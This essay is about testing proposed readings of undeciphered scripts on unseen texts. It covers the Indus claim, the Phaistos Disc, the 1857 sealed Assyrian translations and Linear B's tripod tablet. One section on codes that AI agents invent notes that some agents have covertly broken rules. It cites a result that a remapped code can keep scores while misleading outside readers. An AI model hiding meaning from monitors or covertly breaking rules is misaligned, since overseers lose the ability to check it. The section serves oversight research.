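# Testing claimed readings of unknown scripts and of codes invented by AI agents on unseen material

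## What a reading is and how unseen text can test it

Decipherment means working out what the signs of a writing system stand for after everyone who could read it has died. Scholars have done this for Egyptian hieroglyphs, Linear B (the script of Bronze Age Greek palace accounts) and Maya writing. Several other scripts remain undeciphered, though people regularly claim solutions, which often contradict one another. Decipherers have therefore had to find ways to test a proposed reading, and one of the best is to try it on a text that the person proposing it had never seen. Artificial intelligence researchers now face a related problem. Since about 2016 they have trained programs that develop their own signalling systems, and anyone interpreting these signals can go wrong in much the same way as a decipherer of an ancient script.

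On 24 November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that, working with the AI assistant Claude, he had read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some four thousand years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes the procedure. Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many of the stone seals carry names and titles, laid out as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude guessed what each sign depicts (a fish, for instance), looked up the matching word in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that Tamil proper names fitted the seals best. This produced a table of values for 150 signs, which account for 86 percent of the legible signs.

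The table was built from the seals to make them yield names, so we should expect names whether or not the table is right. As a control, Raj's team scrambled the signs on the seals and tried the three languages again, reasoning that a sound method should find nothing to read there. But if real seals follow a fixed order, any language with names of roughly that shape may do better on real seals than on scrambled ones. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese and got a Japanese reading of the same seal. This shows that the method can produce a sensible-looking result from wrong values, though one seal does not show that Japanese fits the whole set as well as Tamil does.

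A *sign* is one unit of a script or code, such as the fish on an Indus seal or a discrete symbol in an AI agent's message. Its *sign value* is the sound, word or concept assigned to it. A *reading* is a claimed set of sign values and the rules for combining them, which anyone can use to work out what a message is supposed to mean. The *corpus* is all the available texts or messages in the system. A *held-out text* is one that played no part in making the reading and is used only to test it. A *rival reading*, such as Garlapati's Japanese version, is a different reading that goes through the same test. Critics sometimes build one as a control.

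A reading can also succeed at one level and fail at another. Ignasi-Xavier Adiego, who helped to decipher the Carian alphabet of ancient Anatolia, distinguishes deciphering a script from interpreting its language in a chapter of *Writing from Invention to Decipherment* (2024), edited by Ferrara, Montecchi and Valério. Scholars can pronounce the inscriptions in the main variety of ancient Iberian script, but they understand almost nothing in them apart from personal names. Interpreting a text before establishing the values of its signs is riskier because, as Adiego notes, nobody can show the interpretation to be false. A claimed reading becomes testable once it includes sign values that other people can apply to another text.

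### Why fit to the original text is weak evidence

The Phaistos Disc is a clay disc from Minoan Crete with 241 stamped signs. *How Not to Decipher the Phaistos Disc* (Duhoux 2000) lists proposed readings in Basque, Chinese, Dravidian, Greek, Hittite, Luwian, Semitic, Slavic and Sumerian, among others. At most one can be right, yet each satisfied its author. Jean Faucounau, whose book Duhoux was reviewing, called his own grid of values complete and definitive except for one sign, and offered some thirty proofs, most of which he considered decisive on their own.

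Duhoux's review also shows where such confidence can come from. Faucounau's grid mixes ordinary syllables with lone consonants and with clusters such as *kri* and *pro*, a combination found in no deciphered Aegean script. Other decipherers let one sign have different sounds in different places. Paul Faure even added signs to the text to make it read the way he wanted. Apart from Faure's tampering, these are *free adjustments*, choices still open to someone applying a reading, and they make a chance fit more likely.

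Their effect grows quickly. Take a five-sign inscription, about the usual length for the Indus script, and suppose that a reader allows three possible values for every sign. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 ways to read it. If one string in a hundred happens to look like a name in the chosen language, the reader can expect two or three acceptable names from that inscription even when every value in the table is wrong. With a single value for each sign, the chance of an acceptable name is one in a hundred. (The figures are invented, but the multiplication works the same way for any script.)

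Statisticians call this problem overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, even if they are pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will predict an eleventh. The usual remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and score it on the rest. In a decipherment, the sign values correspond to the coefficients. The Phaistos Disc has 45 different signs, so a decipherer must choose about 45 values and has 241 signs of text to check them against.

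Philosophers of science disagree about how far this holds. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to existing data, is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. On that view, fit to the original corpus is still some evidence for a reading, provided that the decipherer made few free adjustments and declared them. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation even has one advantage, because if a theorist fitted the theory to the data, it is less likely that someone manipulated or made up the data to suit the theory. That may hold in general, but Faure altered the text even though he was free to choose his values.

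A reading can do well on a new text even when some of its values are wrong. Yarkoni (2017) makes a similar point about psychology, where the model closest to the process that produced the data is not always the one that predicts best.

### What makes a held-out test strong

A held-out test is strong when the author fixed the reading before the text became available, the text is independent of the corpus used to develop the reading, someone other than the author applies the reading, and evidence outside the text shows what the text should mean.

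A decipherer who fixes a reading before the test can't adjust it to fit the unseen text. *State of the field*, a survey article on prediction in science, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results when she had only fitted her theory to them afterwards. Most people feel that she has cheated, which is hard to explain unless a real prediction would have given her theory more support. Fixing a reading means publishing all of it, including every alternative value for a sign and every rule about sounds that the scribes may have left out. A decipherer who publishes only the main values can still make up the rest during the test.

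A newly found text can be a less independent test of a reading than it seems. If most Indus seals follow one formula, a newly excavated seal with the same opening and closing will seem to confirm any reading that already fits the formula, even though its text is almost the same as earlier ones. For this reason, specialists in Maya writing want sign values tested in varied contexts. Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, cites David Stuart's rule that the most convincing sign values hold up in at least three independent contexts.

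Even a fixed table leaves room for judgement, such as whether two similar shapes are the same sign or where one word ends and the next begins. An author who hopes for a particular result will tend to settle these questions in its favour, often without noticing. A second person has less reason to be biased, and also finds out whether the reading is complete enough for a stranger to use. Outsiders have sometimes done this uninvited. Brigham Young University's *Mesoamerican relic provides new clues to mysterious ancient writing system* reports that two archaeologists tried another team's values for the Isthmian script of southern Mexico on a newly surfaced mask.

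Without outside evidence, a reading can be judged only by whether it sounds plausible, and the Phaistos Disc shows how little that standard excludes. A picture beside a caption is far better evidence, and so is a translation into a known language, provided it translates the same text. Adiego describes Egyptian–Carian funerary stones whose two inscriptions are unrelated, probably because people had reused the stones for someone else. In 1975 a scholar mistook them for true bilinguals, which brought a good deal of confusion into his decipherment.

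Success on held-out text also gives no reason to prefer a reading over a rival that does equally well. Critics can make this comparison by producing a rival reading themselves. *Yet Another “Decipherment” of the Isthmian Writing2 System* (Vonk 2020) does so by reading the Isthmian texts in a different language from the one that earlier decipherers had chosen.

### Coe's five conditions

Whether anyone can run a good test depends partly on what has survived. Michael Coe, an archaeologist and historian of the Maya decipherment, listed five conditions that he thought every successful decipherment had depended on. Zender restates them as follows.

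- Decipherers must know the type of script, which the number of different signs usually gives away: fewer than forty suggest an alphabet, forty to a hundred a syllabary, and more than a few hundred a mixture of word signs and sound signs.
- The corpus must be large and varied enough for comparisons, with at least a few long texts.
- Decipherers must know the language, or be able to reconstruct it from related languages or from records in another language or script.
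- They must know the cultural context, above all the names of places and rulers, and a proposed reading has to make sense within it.
- They need a bilingual text or a similar constraint, such as pictures that accompany the writing or signs that are recognisable pictures themselves.

Zender uses the conditions to judge how much anyone can learn from a script, since each one that holds makes the result firmer. Maya writing meets all five. The Indus script does much worse, because its inscriptions are very short, it has no bilingual text, and there is no agreement about its language. In such cases a decipherer may guess what a text contains, such as the names of known kings, and use the guess in place of a translation. Georg Friedrich Grotefend made progress on Old Persian this way. But Zender, following the linguist Peter Daniels, warns that a bad guess of this kind is the most common cause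 of failed decipherments, and that the guess itself cannot count as evidence for the reading.

The Phaistos Disc poses a more basic problem because there is no second text of any length in its script to hold out for testing. *Decipherment of Linear A*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, cites the disc as a prime example of a text whose decipherment nobody can prove or disprove. The amount of text needed depends on the number of signs and on how freely the reader may adjust their values.

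### Codes that nobody designed

An *emergent code* is a signalling system that AI agents develop during training or interaction without anyone designing it. Researchers study these codes to learn how human languages arise and change, and in the hope of explaining what a neural network has learned. The codes also matter for safety because AI agents are doing more and more work, some have covertly broken rules, and the people who oversee them need to know what their messages mean.

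Most of this research uses some version of the *referential game*, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the basic form. Suppose, for example, that there are four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

1. One neural network, the *sender*, gets one of the objects as its target, in the form of a list of numbers. It produces a message, here two symbols long, and each symbol is either *k* or *m*.
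2. A second network, the *receiver*, gets the message and the candidate objects, here all four. It has no other information about which one is the target, and it picks one.
3. If the pick is right, both networks earn a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside each network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and the next round starts.

In the first rounds the messages mean nothing. By chance, the sender might produce *km* slightly more often for the red circle than for the other objects, and the receiver might pick the red circle slightly more often after *km*. When these two tendencies coincide, the reward strengthens both. Over enough rounds, the pair can settle on a stable set of messages. Other versions involve more agents. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), for example, draws the two players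 for each round from a larger population.

Nobody decides that *k* means red. The reward depends only on the receiver's pick. Four messages can be matched to four objects in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and all 24 give a perfect score. In eight of them, one position in the message gives the colour and the other gives the shape, so a reader could draw up a table of sign values. In the other sixteen, one position gives either colour or shape, but a symbol in the other position means "red circle or blue square" or a similar combination for which English has no word. The code a pair arrives at can depend on the random numbers it started from, so a second *training run*, meaning a complete training from a new starting point, may produce a different code.

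Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result for a related game, in which the receiver has to reconstruct the target instead of choosing it from a set of candidates. If every message is replaced with another according to one consistent scheme, and the receiver reverses the scheme before acting, every score stays the same. But an outsider who takes the messages at face value would now read different claims in them. A high score in the game is therefore evidence that the code works between sender and receiver. It cannot show that anyone's table of symbol meanings is correct, so the table needs a separate test.

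## Four sealed translations of an Assyrian inscription in 1857

By the 1850s a handful of scholars were reading Assyrian cuneiform, wedge-shaped writing pressed into clay, with a table of sign values that many of their colleagues did not accept. Most of the values came from Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat. Torres Torres (2007), in *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, traces the work back to an inscription of the Persian king Darius on a cliff at Behistun in Iran, which gives the same text in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian. Scholars could read the Old Persian version by 1846, so they could look for its names in the Babylonian one. The name of Darius's father, Hystaspes, appears there as *uš-ta-as-pa*, which suggests sounds for four signs. Babylonian and Assyrian are both forms of Akkadian, a language related to Hebrew,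 so the same values should also work on Assyrian texts.

Hincks and Rawlinson faced more than 600 signs. Some stand for whole words and others for syllables, and a single sign can have several syllable values. Critics objected that readers with so much freedom could make a text mean almost anything, and that the Assyrians could never have read such a script. At least one doubter preferred a rival reading. In a piece reproduced by the Talbot Project, William Henry Fox Talbot compares the two systems on a single phrase, which Rawlinson always translated as "Darius the king says" and a Mr Forster took to describe an engraver carving captives tied to one rope.

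Talbot, better known as a pioneer of photography, had come to Assyrian later than Hincks and Rawlinson and used their sign values. Early in 1857 he obtained an advance copy of a British Museum lithograph of the text on a clay cylinder. The text recorded the wars, hunts and temple-building of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. Rawlinson was supervising the museum's lithographs and had announced that he would publish translations of them. Talbot realised that if other scholars waited for Rawlinson's translation and then endorsed it, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority. A translation that someone else had finished before Rawlinson's appeared, without consulting him, would be harder to dismiss.

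On 17 March Talbot therefore sent his own translation to the Royal Asiatic Society in London in a sealed packet, and asked the Society not to open it until the lithographs were published. He thought the inscription suited the test because it changes subject abruptly and is full of names and specific facts, which a reader can't easily guess from context.

### How the Society ran the test

Rawlinson proposed that the Society's council take up the idea. The council asked him, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born Assyriologist who had settled in France, to submit their own sealed translations.

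The four translators did not work under equal conditions. Rawlinson had charge of the lithograph. Talbot's notebook in the British Library contains a draft of his translation from six weeks before he proposed the test, and he told the book collector Sir Thomas Phillipps on 11 March that he had finished. The Society's secretary wrote to Hincks about the plan nearly six weeks later (Royal Asiatic Society, *Letter from Edwin Norris to Rev. Edward Hincks, 20 April 1857*). Hincks also received his copy of the text late, and he translated only 28 of its 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, working from an imperfect copy he had made himself. He wrote in English, and the examiners wished he had used French.

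The Society invited six examiners: the Dean of St Paul's, the historian George Grote, the Egyptologist Sir Gardner Wilkinson, the philosopher of science William Whewell, the Syriac scholar William Cureton, and the Society's president, the Sanskrit scholar Horace Hayman Wilson. Cureton and Wilson could not come to the opening of the packets, and Whewell left before the comparison began. The other three compared the versions passage by passage, and Wilson wrote a separate report with a verdict on each paragraph. The examiners had to judge only how closely the translations matched, not how Hincks and Rawlinson had arrived at their sign values.

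In 1861 the Royal Asiatic Society printed the reports and the four versions in its journal as *Comparative Translations*, with the versions in parallel columns so that readers could judge for themselves. The Society corrected some clerical errors but did not let the translators improve their versions, though some translators could probably have explained away a few of the differences.

### How closely the versions matched

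The account of the king's first campaign gives a fair idea of what agreement looked like. Here are the main points in paraphrase.

| | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy | 20,000 Muskayans and five kings | 20,000 men of the city of Sirki and five kings | 20,000 Muskians and five kings | 20,000 men of the Moschi and five kings |
| What they had done | Held Alza and Purukhuz for fifty years | Spent fifty years in the cities of Alzi and Burulizinash | Occupied Alji and Puruluji for fifty years | Ruled the fifty tribes of Alzi and Burupzi |
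| Tribute owed to the god Ashur | They did not pay it | They took it for themselves | They took it by force | Ashur granted it to Tiglath-Pileser |
| Earlier kings | None had dared to fight them | They had killed the last one in battle | None had dared to fight them | Not translated |
| 6,000 survivors | Given to the king's subjects as slaves | Shared out among his subjects as spoil | Counted as people of his own country | Not translated |

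The four men were clearly reading the same story, though their translations differ in places. Oppert wrote of fifty tribes where the others wrote of fifty years, and Talbot wrote of a dead king where Rawlinson and Hincks wrote of timid kings. Wilson thought Rawlinson and Talbot agreed on this passage almost as closely as any two translators could.

The examiners were impressed by how well the numbers matched. But as Wilkinson pointed out, the scribe had written them with number signs instead of spelling them out, so this agreement is no evidence for the sounds of the other signs.

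A list of 39 countries tests the sounds much better, because the story would not help a reader guess the names. Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert all read one of them as Miliatruni, and about thirty of the names are nearly the same in all three versions. (Hincks did not translate the passage.) Wilson found at most three real differences in the whole list, but at least five names differ substantially. Rawlinson's Elammi is Talbot's Numi, his Huzula is Oppert's Ubatu, and at least three other names are about as far apart. Two of these others, Likkuna and Likhanubi, are Tarkhuna and Tarkanabi in Talbot's version, which looks like a disagreement over a single sign.

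As a rough calculation, suppose that a name has four signs and that two readers each pick at random between two values for every sign. They will agree on the whole name one time in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, or on two or three names out of 39. Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert did far better than that, so they can't have been choosing values at will. Talbot had explained in the letter he sent with his packet that many signs have only one value, and others always have the same value in a given word, so a trained reader has much less freedom than the critics supposed.

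The translators had more trouble with ordinary words. In one hunting scene, Rawlinson had the king killing wild buffaloes, Hincks correctly had him killing elephants, and Talbot left the word untranslated as *amsi*. Talbot also tended to identify places in the text as famous ones. He took a land that Rawlinson called Muzri and Hincks called Muçur to be Egypt, and a city that they read as Kapshuna or Kipsun to be the biblical Heshbon.

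The translations of one short paragraph differed considerably. In Rawlinson's version, the king says he has left many hunting expeditions out of his record. In Talbot's, he attacks a foreign city that has not paid its tribute, and in Hincks's, he pursues foreign governments that have defaulted on theirs. The inscription describes a hunt soon afterwards, and Wilson suspected that this had influenced Rawlinson's translation. Rawlinson had marked the paragraph as very difficult.

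Grote and the Dean called the agreement "very remarkable" and noted that the translators had often marked a passage as doubtful where their versions differed badly. This is good evidence that they were following a method, because people inventing a translation would have no particular reason to be unsure in the same places. Wilkinson judged that the versions agreed as well as independent translations of an Egyptian historical inscription would. Wilson concluded that the test had established the values of the signs "almost definitively", but that the meanings of many words were still unsettled.

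### What sealed versions cannot rule out

Comparing four sealed translations guarded well against invention, since people working separately were unlikely to invent the same translation, and the seals kept anyone from changing a translation to match the others. But the design couldn't undo what the translators had already learned from one another. They had read each other's work, and Wilson conceded that they agreed on the names partly because they had all adopted the sound values proposed by Rawlinson and Hincks. If one of those values was wrong, all four would make the same mistake, even if they worked honestly.

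The four translators seem to have shared a mistake at least once. Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition of the inscription, gives Katmuhi as the name of a land that the king's enemies had invaded. The translators called it Comukha, Kummikhi, Qummukh and Dummukh. All four ended the first syllable in *m* rather than *t*, presumably because they had learned the same wrong value for a sign.

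Agreement about meaning could also mislead. For example, a majority vote among the four versions would have got two points wrong. Rawlinson and Talbot both wrote that the king gave the 6,000 survivors away. Only Hincks matched the modern translation, in which the king counts them as people of his land. Rawlinson, Talbot and Hincks all wrote that the enemy withheld or seized the tribute due to Ashur, whereas the modern translation has "who bore tribute and tithe".

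The examiners found that the translations by Rawlinson and Hincks, who had studied the script longest, matched most closely. The two may have agreed because practice had made them more accurate, or because they shared the mistakes in the table, which they had done the most to build.

The comparison had other weak points. Tiglath-Pileser's scribes used stock phrases, describing city after city as burnt, destroyed and overthrown. Once two translators agree on such a phrase, they will agree every time it recurs, so the extra matches add very little evidence. Talbot left out passages he found obscure, which avoided some disagreements. The examiners had no agreed scale for rating the matches, and Wilson's verdicts range from "very near" to "some agreement; some differences".

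The Society also did not put a rival reading through the same test. It could have asked two of Forster's followers to translate the inscription separately. If their translations had differed greatly, the agreement among the other four translators would have been stronger evidence for their reading. Matching translations would have shown that readers can agree even when they use a wrong system.

When several people apply a reading separately and get the same result, they show that others can learn the method and that it leaves them little room for free adjustment. This answered the critics of 1857, who had complained of such freedom. But people who have learned the same wrong sign values will also agree if the rules are strict enough. Only outside evidence, such as the pictures beside the words on a Linear B tablet, can show whether the values are correct.

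Talbot again worked without consulting other scholars on a later set of translations, *Assyrian Tests Translated*, in which he called agreement between independent enquirers "a cogent argument, and persuasive to all candid minds". Such agreement did persuade people, and Torres Torres treats the Society's test as the point when the academic world accepted the decipherment.

### The evidence from outside the test

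The decipherers already had some outside evidence in 1857. From the Persian monument at Behistun, they had a Babylonian text with a translation they could read. The examiners also noticed that many names in the new inscription resembled names in the Bible and other ancient writings. Rawlinson and Talbot, for instance, both found Carchemish, a city on the Euphrates mentioned in the Bible. Scholars had worked out many of the sign values from the Behistun monument, which is more than five centuries younger than Tiglath-Pileser's cylinder. If those values had been badly wrong, they would have been unlikely to produce the name of a real city in the right region.

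The modern edition confirms much of what the four translators wrote, including the 20,000 men, the five kings, the fifty years and the 6,000 survivors. It also gives 25 captured cities, as Talbot did, where Rawlinson had 27. The translations are less reliable about what was being counted. Rawlinson, Talbot and Hincks all read 180 of something among the loot from one city. Rawlinson took these to be iron vessels, Talbot tentatively suggested some measure of treasure, and Hincks had loads of wood, but the modern edition has copper kettles. The storm god, whom the four called Vul, Yem, Iv and Ao, is Adad in the modern translation. The scribe wrote his name with a word sign, which doesn't show how it was pronounced, but Rawlinson and Talbot still recognised a god of tempests and thunder from the description.

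The modern edition is not a fully independent check, because later Assyriologists built on the values that Hincks and Rawlinson had found. Texts in two scripts give better evidence. In the 1860s Rawlinson published Assyrian tablets with short notes in an alphabetic script that scholars could already read, and some names appear in both scripts. A small group of much later tablets from Babylonia, now called the Graeco-Babyloniaca, was written by people who still knew how to pronounce the signs. These tablets have Sumerian or Akkadian in cuneiform on one side and the same words in Greek letters on the other.

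## Linear B and the tripod tablet

Clerks in the palaces of Bronze Age Greece kept accounts in a script now called Linear B, and they often drew what they were counting. A tablet might name swords in syllable signs and then show a small sword followed by a number. Scholars call such a picture-like sign an *ideogram*. It shows what an entry is about, even to someone who can't read the words. Anyone can therefore check a reading of Linear B against the drawing beside it, a test the examiners of 1857 did not have.

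Arthur Evans dug up the first large group of tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900, and the American archaeologist Carl Blegen found more at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1939. Michael Ventris, an English architect who worked on the script in his spare time, deciphered Linear B in 1952. John Chadwick, a Cambridge specialist in Greek dialects, joined him that summer and later wrote the main account of how Ventris did it, *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958).

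### How Ventris built the grid

Linear B has more than eighty syllable signs. Ventris began by working out which of them sounded partly alike, before he knew what any of them sounded like. In Latin, for example, the word for "lord" is *dominus*, *domini* or *domino*, depending on its role in the sentence. In a syllable script it would end in *-nu*, *-ni* or *-no*, so the last sign would change while its consonant stayed the same. When a Linear B word appeared with different last signs, Ventris inferred that those signs shared a consonant. The American scholar Alice Kober had found the first examples of this pattern.

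Ventris used grammatical gender to work out which signs shared a vowel. In Latin, for example, the masculine forms *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* share one vowel in their endings, and the feminine forms *domina*, *bona* and *serva* share another. He could tell masculine words from feminine ones because they stood next to drawings of men or women.

By September 1951 he had a grid with five columns for the vowels and fifteen rows for the consonants. The grid left him much less freedom, because once he gave a sound to one sign, its whole row got the same consonant and its whole column the same vowel. In principle, twenty choices would settle about fifty signs. (Some of the signs were in the wrong place, and he moved them later.)

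In June 1952 Ventris gave trial sounds to a few signs. He took one for *a* because it was so common at the start of words. Two others looked like *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. These gave him the *n* row and the *i* column of his grid, and so the sign *ni* where they crossed. He then looked for the names of Cretan towns and found a word that began with *a* and had *ni* as its third sign. He took it for Amnisos, the harbour town of Knossos, spelt *a-mi-ni-so*. That gave him *so*, and another name with the same ending came out as *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. The words for "boy" and "girl" became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, which fit the early Greek forms *korwos* and *korwa*.

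Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan. When he sent this work to his colleagues, he called it "a frivolous digression" and warned them that the Greek hypothesis would probably lead nowhere. He was therefore less likely than most decipherers to have interpreted the evidence to favour the answer he reached.

### What they had written down by November 1952

Ventris announced the result on BBC radio in July. Chadwick was listening and copied out the table of values, expecting it to prove illusory, according to Killen and Morpurgo Davies's memoir of him (2002). Within four days he had found 23 plausible Greek words, some new to Ventris. He and Ventris also found that they had separately worked out some of the same new values. Ventris remarked that a court of law might suspect him of having "pre-cooked" the material. Their agreement was good evidence that someone else could use the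 method, but, as in 1857, both had started from the same table.

They finished a joint article, *Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives*, in November 1952. It gave values for 65 signs and marked seven of them as tentative. One value later turned out to be completely wrong, and a few others needed small changes. The article also set out spelling rules, which Ventris and Chadwick had inferred from the Greek words they thought they had found. These are the main ones:

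- A group of consonants at the start of a syllable gets an extra vowel, so *khrusos* ("gold") becomes *ku-ru-so*.
- The sounds *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* disappear at the end of a syllable, so *khalkos* ("bronze") becomes *ka-ko*.
- An *s* at the start of a word disappears before another consonant.
- One set of signs covers both *r* and *l*, another covers *k*, *kh* and *g*, and a third covers *p*, *ph* and *b*.
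- The spelling does not show whether a vowel is long or short, and usually omits the *i* in sounds such as *ai* and *oi*.

Every rule of this kind is a free adjustment, because it lets a reader supply sounds that the scribe didn't write. But by writing the rules down, Ventris and Chadwick limited how they could read the next text. The American specialist Emmett Bennett received a draft of the article in October 1952, but it wasn't published until autumn 1953.

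### Blegen reads a new tablet

Blegen found more tablets at Pylos in 1952. His team cleaned them over the winter, and nobody examined them closely until the following spring. Blegen then tried Ventris's sound values on some, and in May 1953 he sent Ventris a copy of one that neither Ventris nor Chadwick had seen. "All this seems too good to be true," he wrote. "Is coincidence excluded?" The tablet is now known as Ta 641, or the tripod tablet.

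The tablet has three lines and lists nine groups of vessels. I, II and III in the table below are the lines.

| Line | Main words, in Ventris's values | Drawing | Number | Greek meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | *ti-ri-po-de* | Cauldron on three legs | 2 | Two tripods |
| I | *ti-ri-po* | Cauldron on three legs | 1 | Tripod |
| I | *ti-ri-po* | Damaged | Lost | Tripod |
| II | *qe-to* | Narrow-necked jar | 3 | Uncertain |
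| II | *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | Pot with four handles | 1 | Larger vessel, four-handled |
| II | *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | Pot with three handles | 2 | Two larger vessels, three-handled |
| II | *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | Pot with four handles | 1 | Smaller vessel, four-handled |
| III | *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | Pot with three handles | 1 | Smaller vessel, three-handled |
| III | *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | Pot with no handles | 1 | Smaller vessel, no handles |

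In the first line, *ti-ri-po* is the Greek *tripos*, "tripod", and it stands beside a drawing of a three-legged vessel. The last five entries are an even better test because so little changes from one to the next. Each begins with *di-pa*, which resembles *depas*, Homer's word for a cup or larger vessel, followed by "larger" or "smaller" and a word about the handles, which are called "ears" in Greek. That word begins with *ti-ri-* ("three") beside the pots with three handles and *qe-to-ro-* ("four", like the Latin *quattuor*) beside those with four. The pot without handles has *a-no-we*, "without ears".

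The drawings provide an independent check on the reading. The scribe made them more than three thousand years before anyone proposed a reading, and anyone can count the handles, even someone who knows no Greek and thinks Ventris was wrong. Part of the match would appear with any table of sound values, because the same signs stand beside both four-handled pots and would give the same word each time. But a wrong table would be very unlikely to make that word "four-eared" and also produce "three-eared" and "earless" in the right places.

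The numbers provide a second check. Early Greek had a special form, the dual, for two of a thing. The tablet has *ti-ri-po* with the number 1 and *ti-ri-po-de* with 2, and *di-pa* with 1 and *di-pa-e* with 2. In all seven tripod and *di-pa* entries where the number survives, the noun has the ending that matches it.

The reading required few new adjustments. To turn *ti-ri-po* into *tripos*, a reader drops an extra vowel and restores a final *s*, and both steps follow the rules of November 1952. *Di-pa* requires a change that the rules did not include, because it has an *i* where Homer's *depas* has an *e*. Chadwick could point to other words with the same change.

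Blegen had also tried the values on other tablets, and he chose which one to send. That selection would matter a good deal if only one or two words had matched, because any large archive will produce a few matches by chance. But on this one small tablet, chance would have to account for the tripods and all five descriptions of handles.

The tablet convinced Bennett, who had been wavering since he saw the draft. According to Tracy's *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B* (2018), Blegen and the Harvard scholar Sterling Dow played an important part in winning over North American scholars.

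### What did not fit

No known Greek word matches *qe-to*, the name of the three narrow-necked jars. Bennett later suggested that it was an early form of *pithos*, a storage jar. This may be right, but the drawing can't confirm it, because *pithos* is only one of several possible names for a jar.

Critics emphasized *me-zo-e* in the first of the *di-pa* entries, a dual form beside the number 1 and among singular words. Chadwick thought the scribe wrote it by mistake because he was already thinking of the next entry, where *me-zo-e* is correct. Scribes certainly made mistakes, some of them obvious because they occur in formulas that the scribes repeated many times. Still, a decipherer who may call any awkward form a mistake has one more way to make a reading fit. Here, Chadwick's explanation accounts for one ending, and the match with the handles doesn't depend on it.

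The descriptions of the tripods were harder to translate. Scholars proposed several translations, all open to objections, and Chadwick complained that he had too many possibilities and no good way to choose between them. We should expect this when spelling rules are loose. The drawing shows that the object is a tripod, but it can't show who made it or where it came from, so several Greek phrases remain possible.

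Chadwick thought one phrase was clear and translated it as "with its legs burnt off". Some critics doubted that anyone would list a useless pot. He replied that other tablets list chariot wheels no longer fit for use.

### The allegation that Ventris had seen the tablet

A. J. Beattie published the fullest attack on the decipherment in 1956, in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*. Beattie was professor of Greek at Edinburgh and had taught Chadwick at Cambridge. Ventris died in a car crash that September, shortly before the article appeared. In 1958 Beattie alleged that Ventris must have seen the tripod tablet, or a copy or photograph of it, and used its words to choose the sound values he gave the signs.

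Blegen answered with dates, which Killen and Morpurgo Davies set out. Ventris first proposed that the language was Greek in a paper dated 1 June 1952. The excavators found one piece of the tablet on 4 June and the other on 10 June. A coating of lime made both pieces unreadable. They stayed in a locked box until late July, when they went to Athens for cleaning. Nobody photographed or copied the tablet before 1953.

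These dates show that Ventris did not get the idea that the language was Greek from the tablet. They are slightly weaker evidence about individual sign values, because he settled some of them, including *qe*, after 1 June. For those values, we rely on Blegen's statement that no copies of the tablet existed until 1953, by which time the joint article was finished.

In 1959 Beattie changed his accusation, claiming in the *Glasgow Herald* that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it, hoping that another would turn up and seem to confirm his sign values. Beattie did not explain how Ventris had got hold of the tablet. Excavation records could not disprove the story, since the tablet supposedly no longer existed, but hardly anyone believed it.

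### Values that must work in several words

Beattie had a better argument in 1956. He accepted that many of the proposed words made good sense, but pointed out that Ventris might have used them to work out the signs' sound values. If so, getting the same words back would not confirm those values. Chadwick admitted that the joint article was partly responsible for this objection, because it had left out the grid as it stood before Ventris added any sounds.

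Chadwick replied that a value has to work in every word where the sign occurs. He illustrated this with an English code, adapted from an anagram that Leonard Palmer, an Oxford philologist, had proposed. The code has two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the nouns are GOD and DOG, the verbs are GO and DO, and the adjectives are GOOD and ODD. A decipherer might find these values by guessing that the first word is GOD, but the guess would then have to produce five other English words, each the right part of speech.

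The example also shows that a wrong reading can turn most of the words into real ones. If the values of X and Z are swapped, the nouns become DOG and GOD and the verbs become DO and GO, which are all English words. Only the adjectives, DOOG and OGG, show that the reading is wrong. A decipherer who had just the first four words could not tell which reading was right, so this kind of check needs many words that share signs.

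Many Linear B words share signs, so a value given to a sign in one word can be checked in others. Chadwick listed eleven words, such as "reins", "bakers", "bronze" and "helmet", that are written with only 14 different signs in 41 places. Every sign occurs at least twice, so changing the value of any one would alter at least two places in the list. He also took a phrase that Beattie might suspect had been used to build the grid, *to-sa pa-ka-na*, "so many swords", which stands beside a drawing of a sword. Its signs also help to spell the name of the Cretan town Phaistos, the personal name Xanthos and the Greek for "all".

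Palmer also noticed a coincidence of sounds on the tripod tablet. Before Ventris knew any of the signs' sounds, he had worked out that a certain sign at the end of a word meant "and", like the Latin *-que*. That sign is *qe*, and it also begins the word for "four-handled". Few languages have a word for "and" that sounds like the start of their word for "four", but Greek does (*te* and *tessares*), and so does Sanskrit (*ca* and *catur*).

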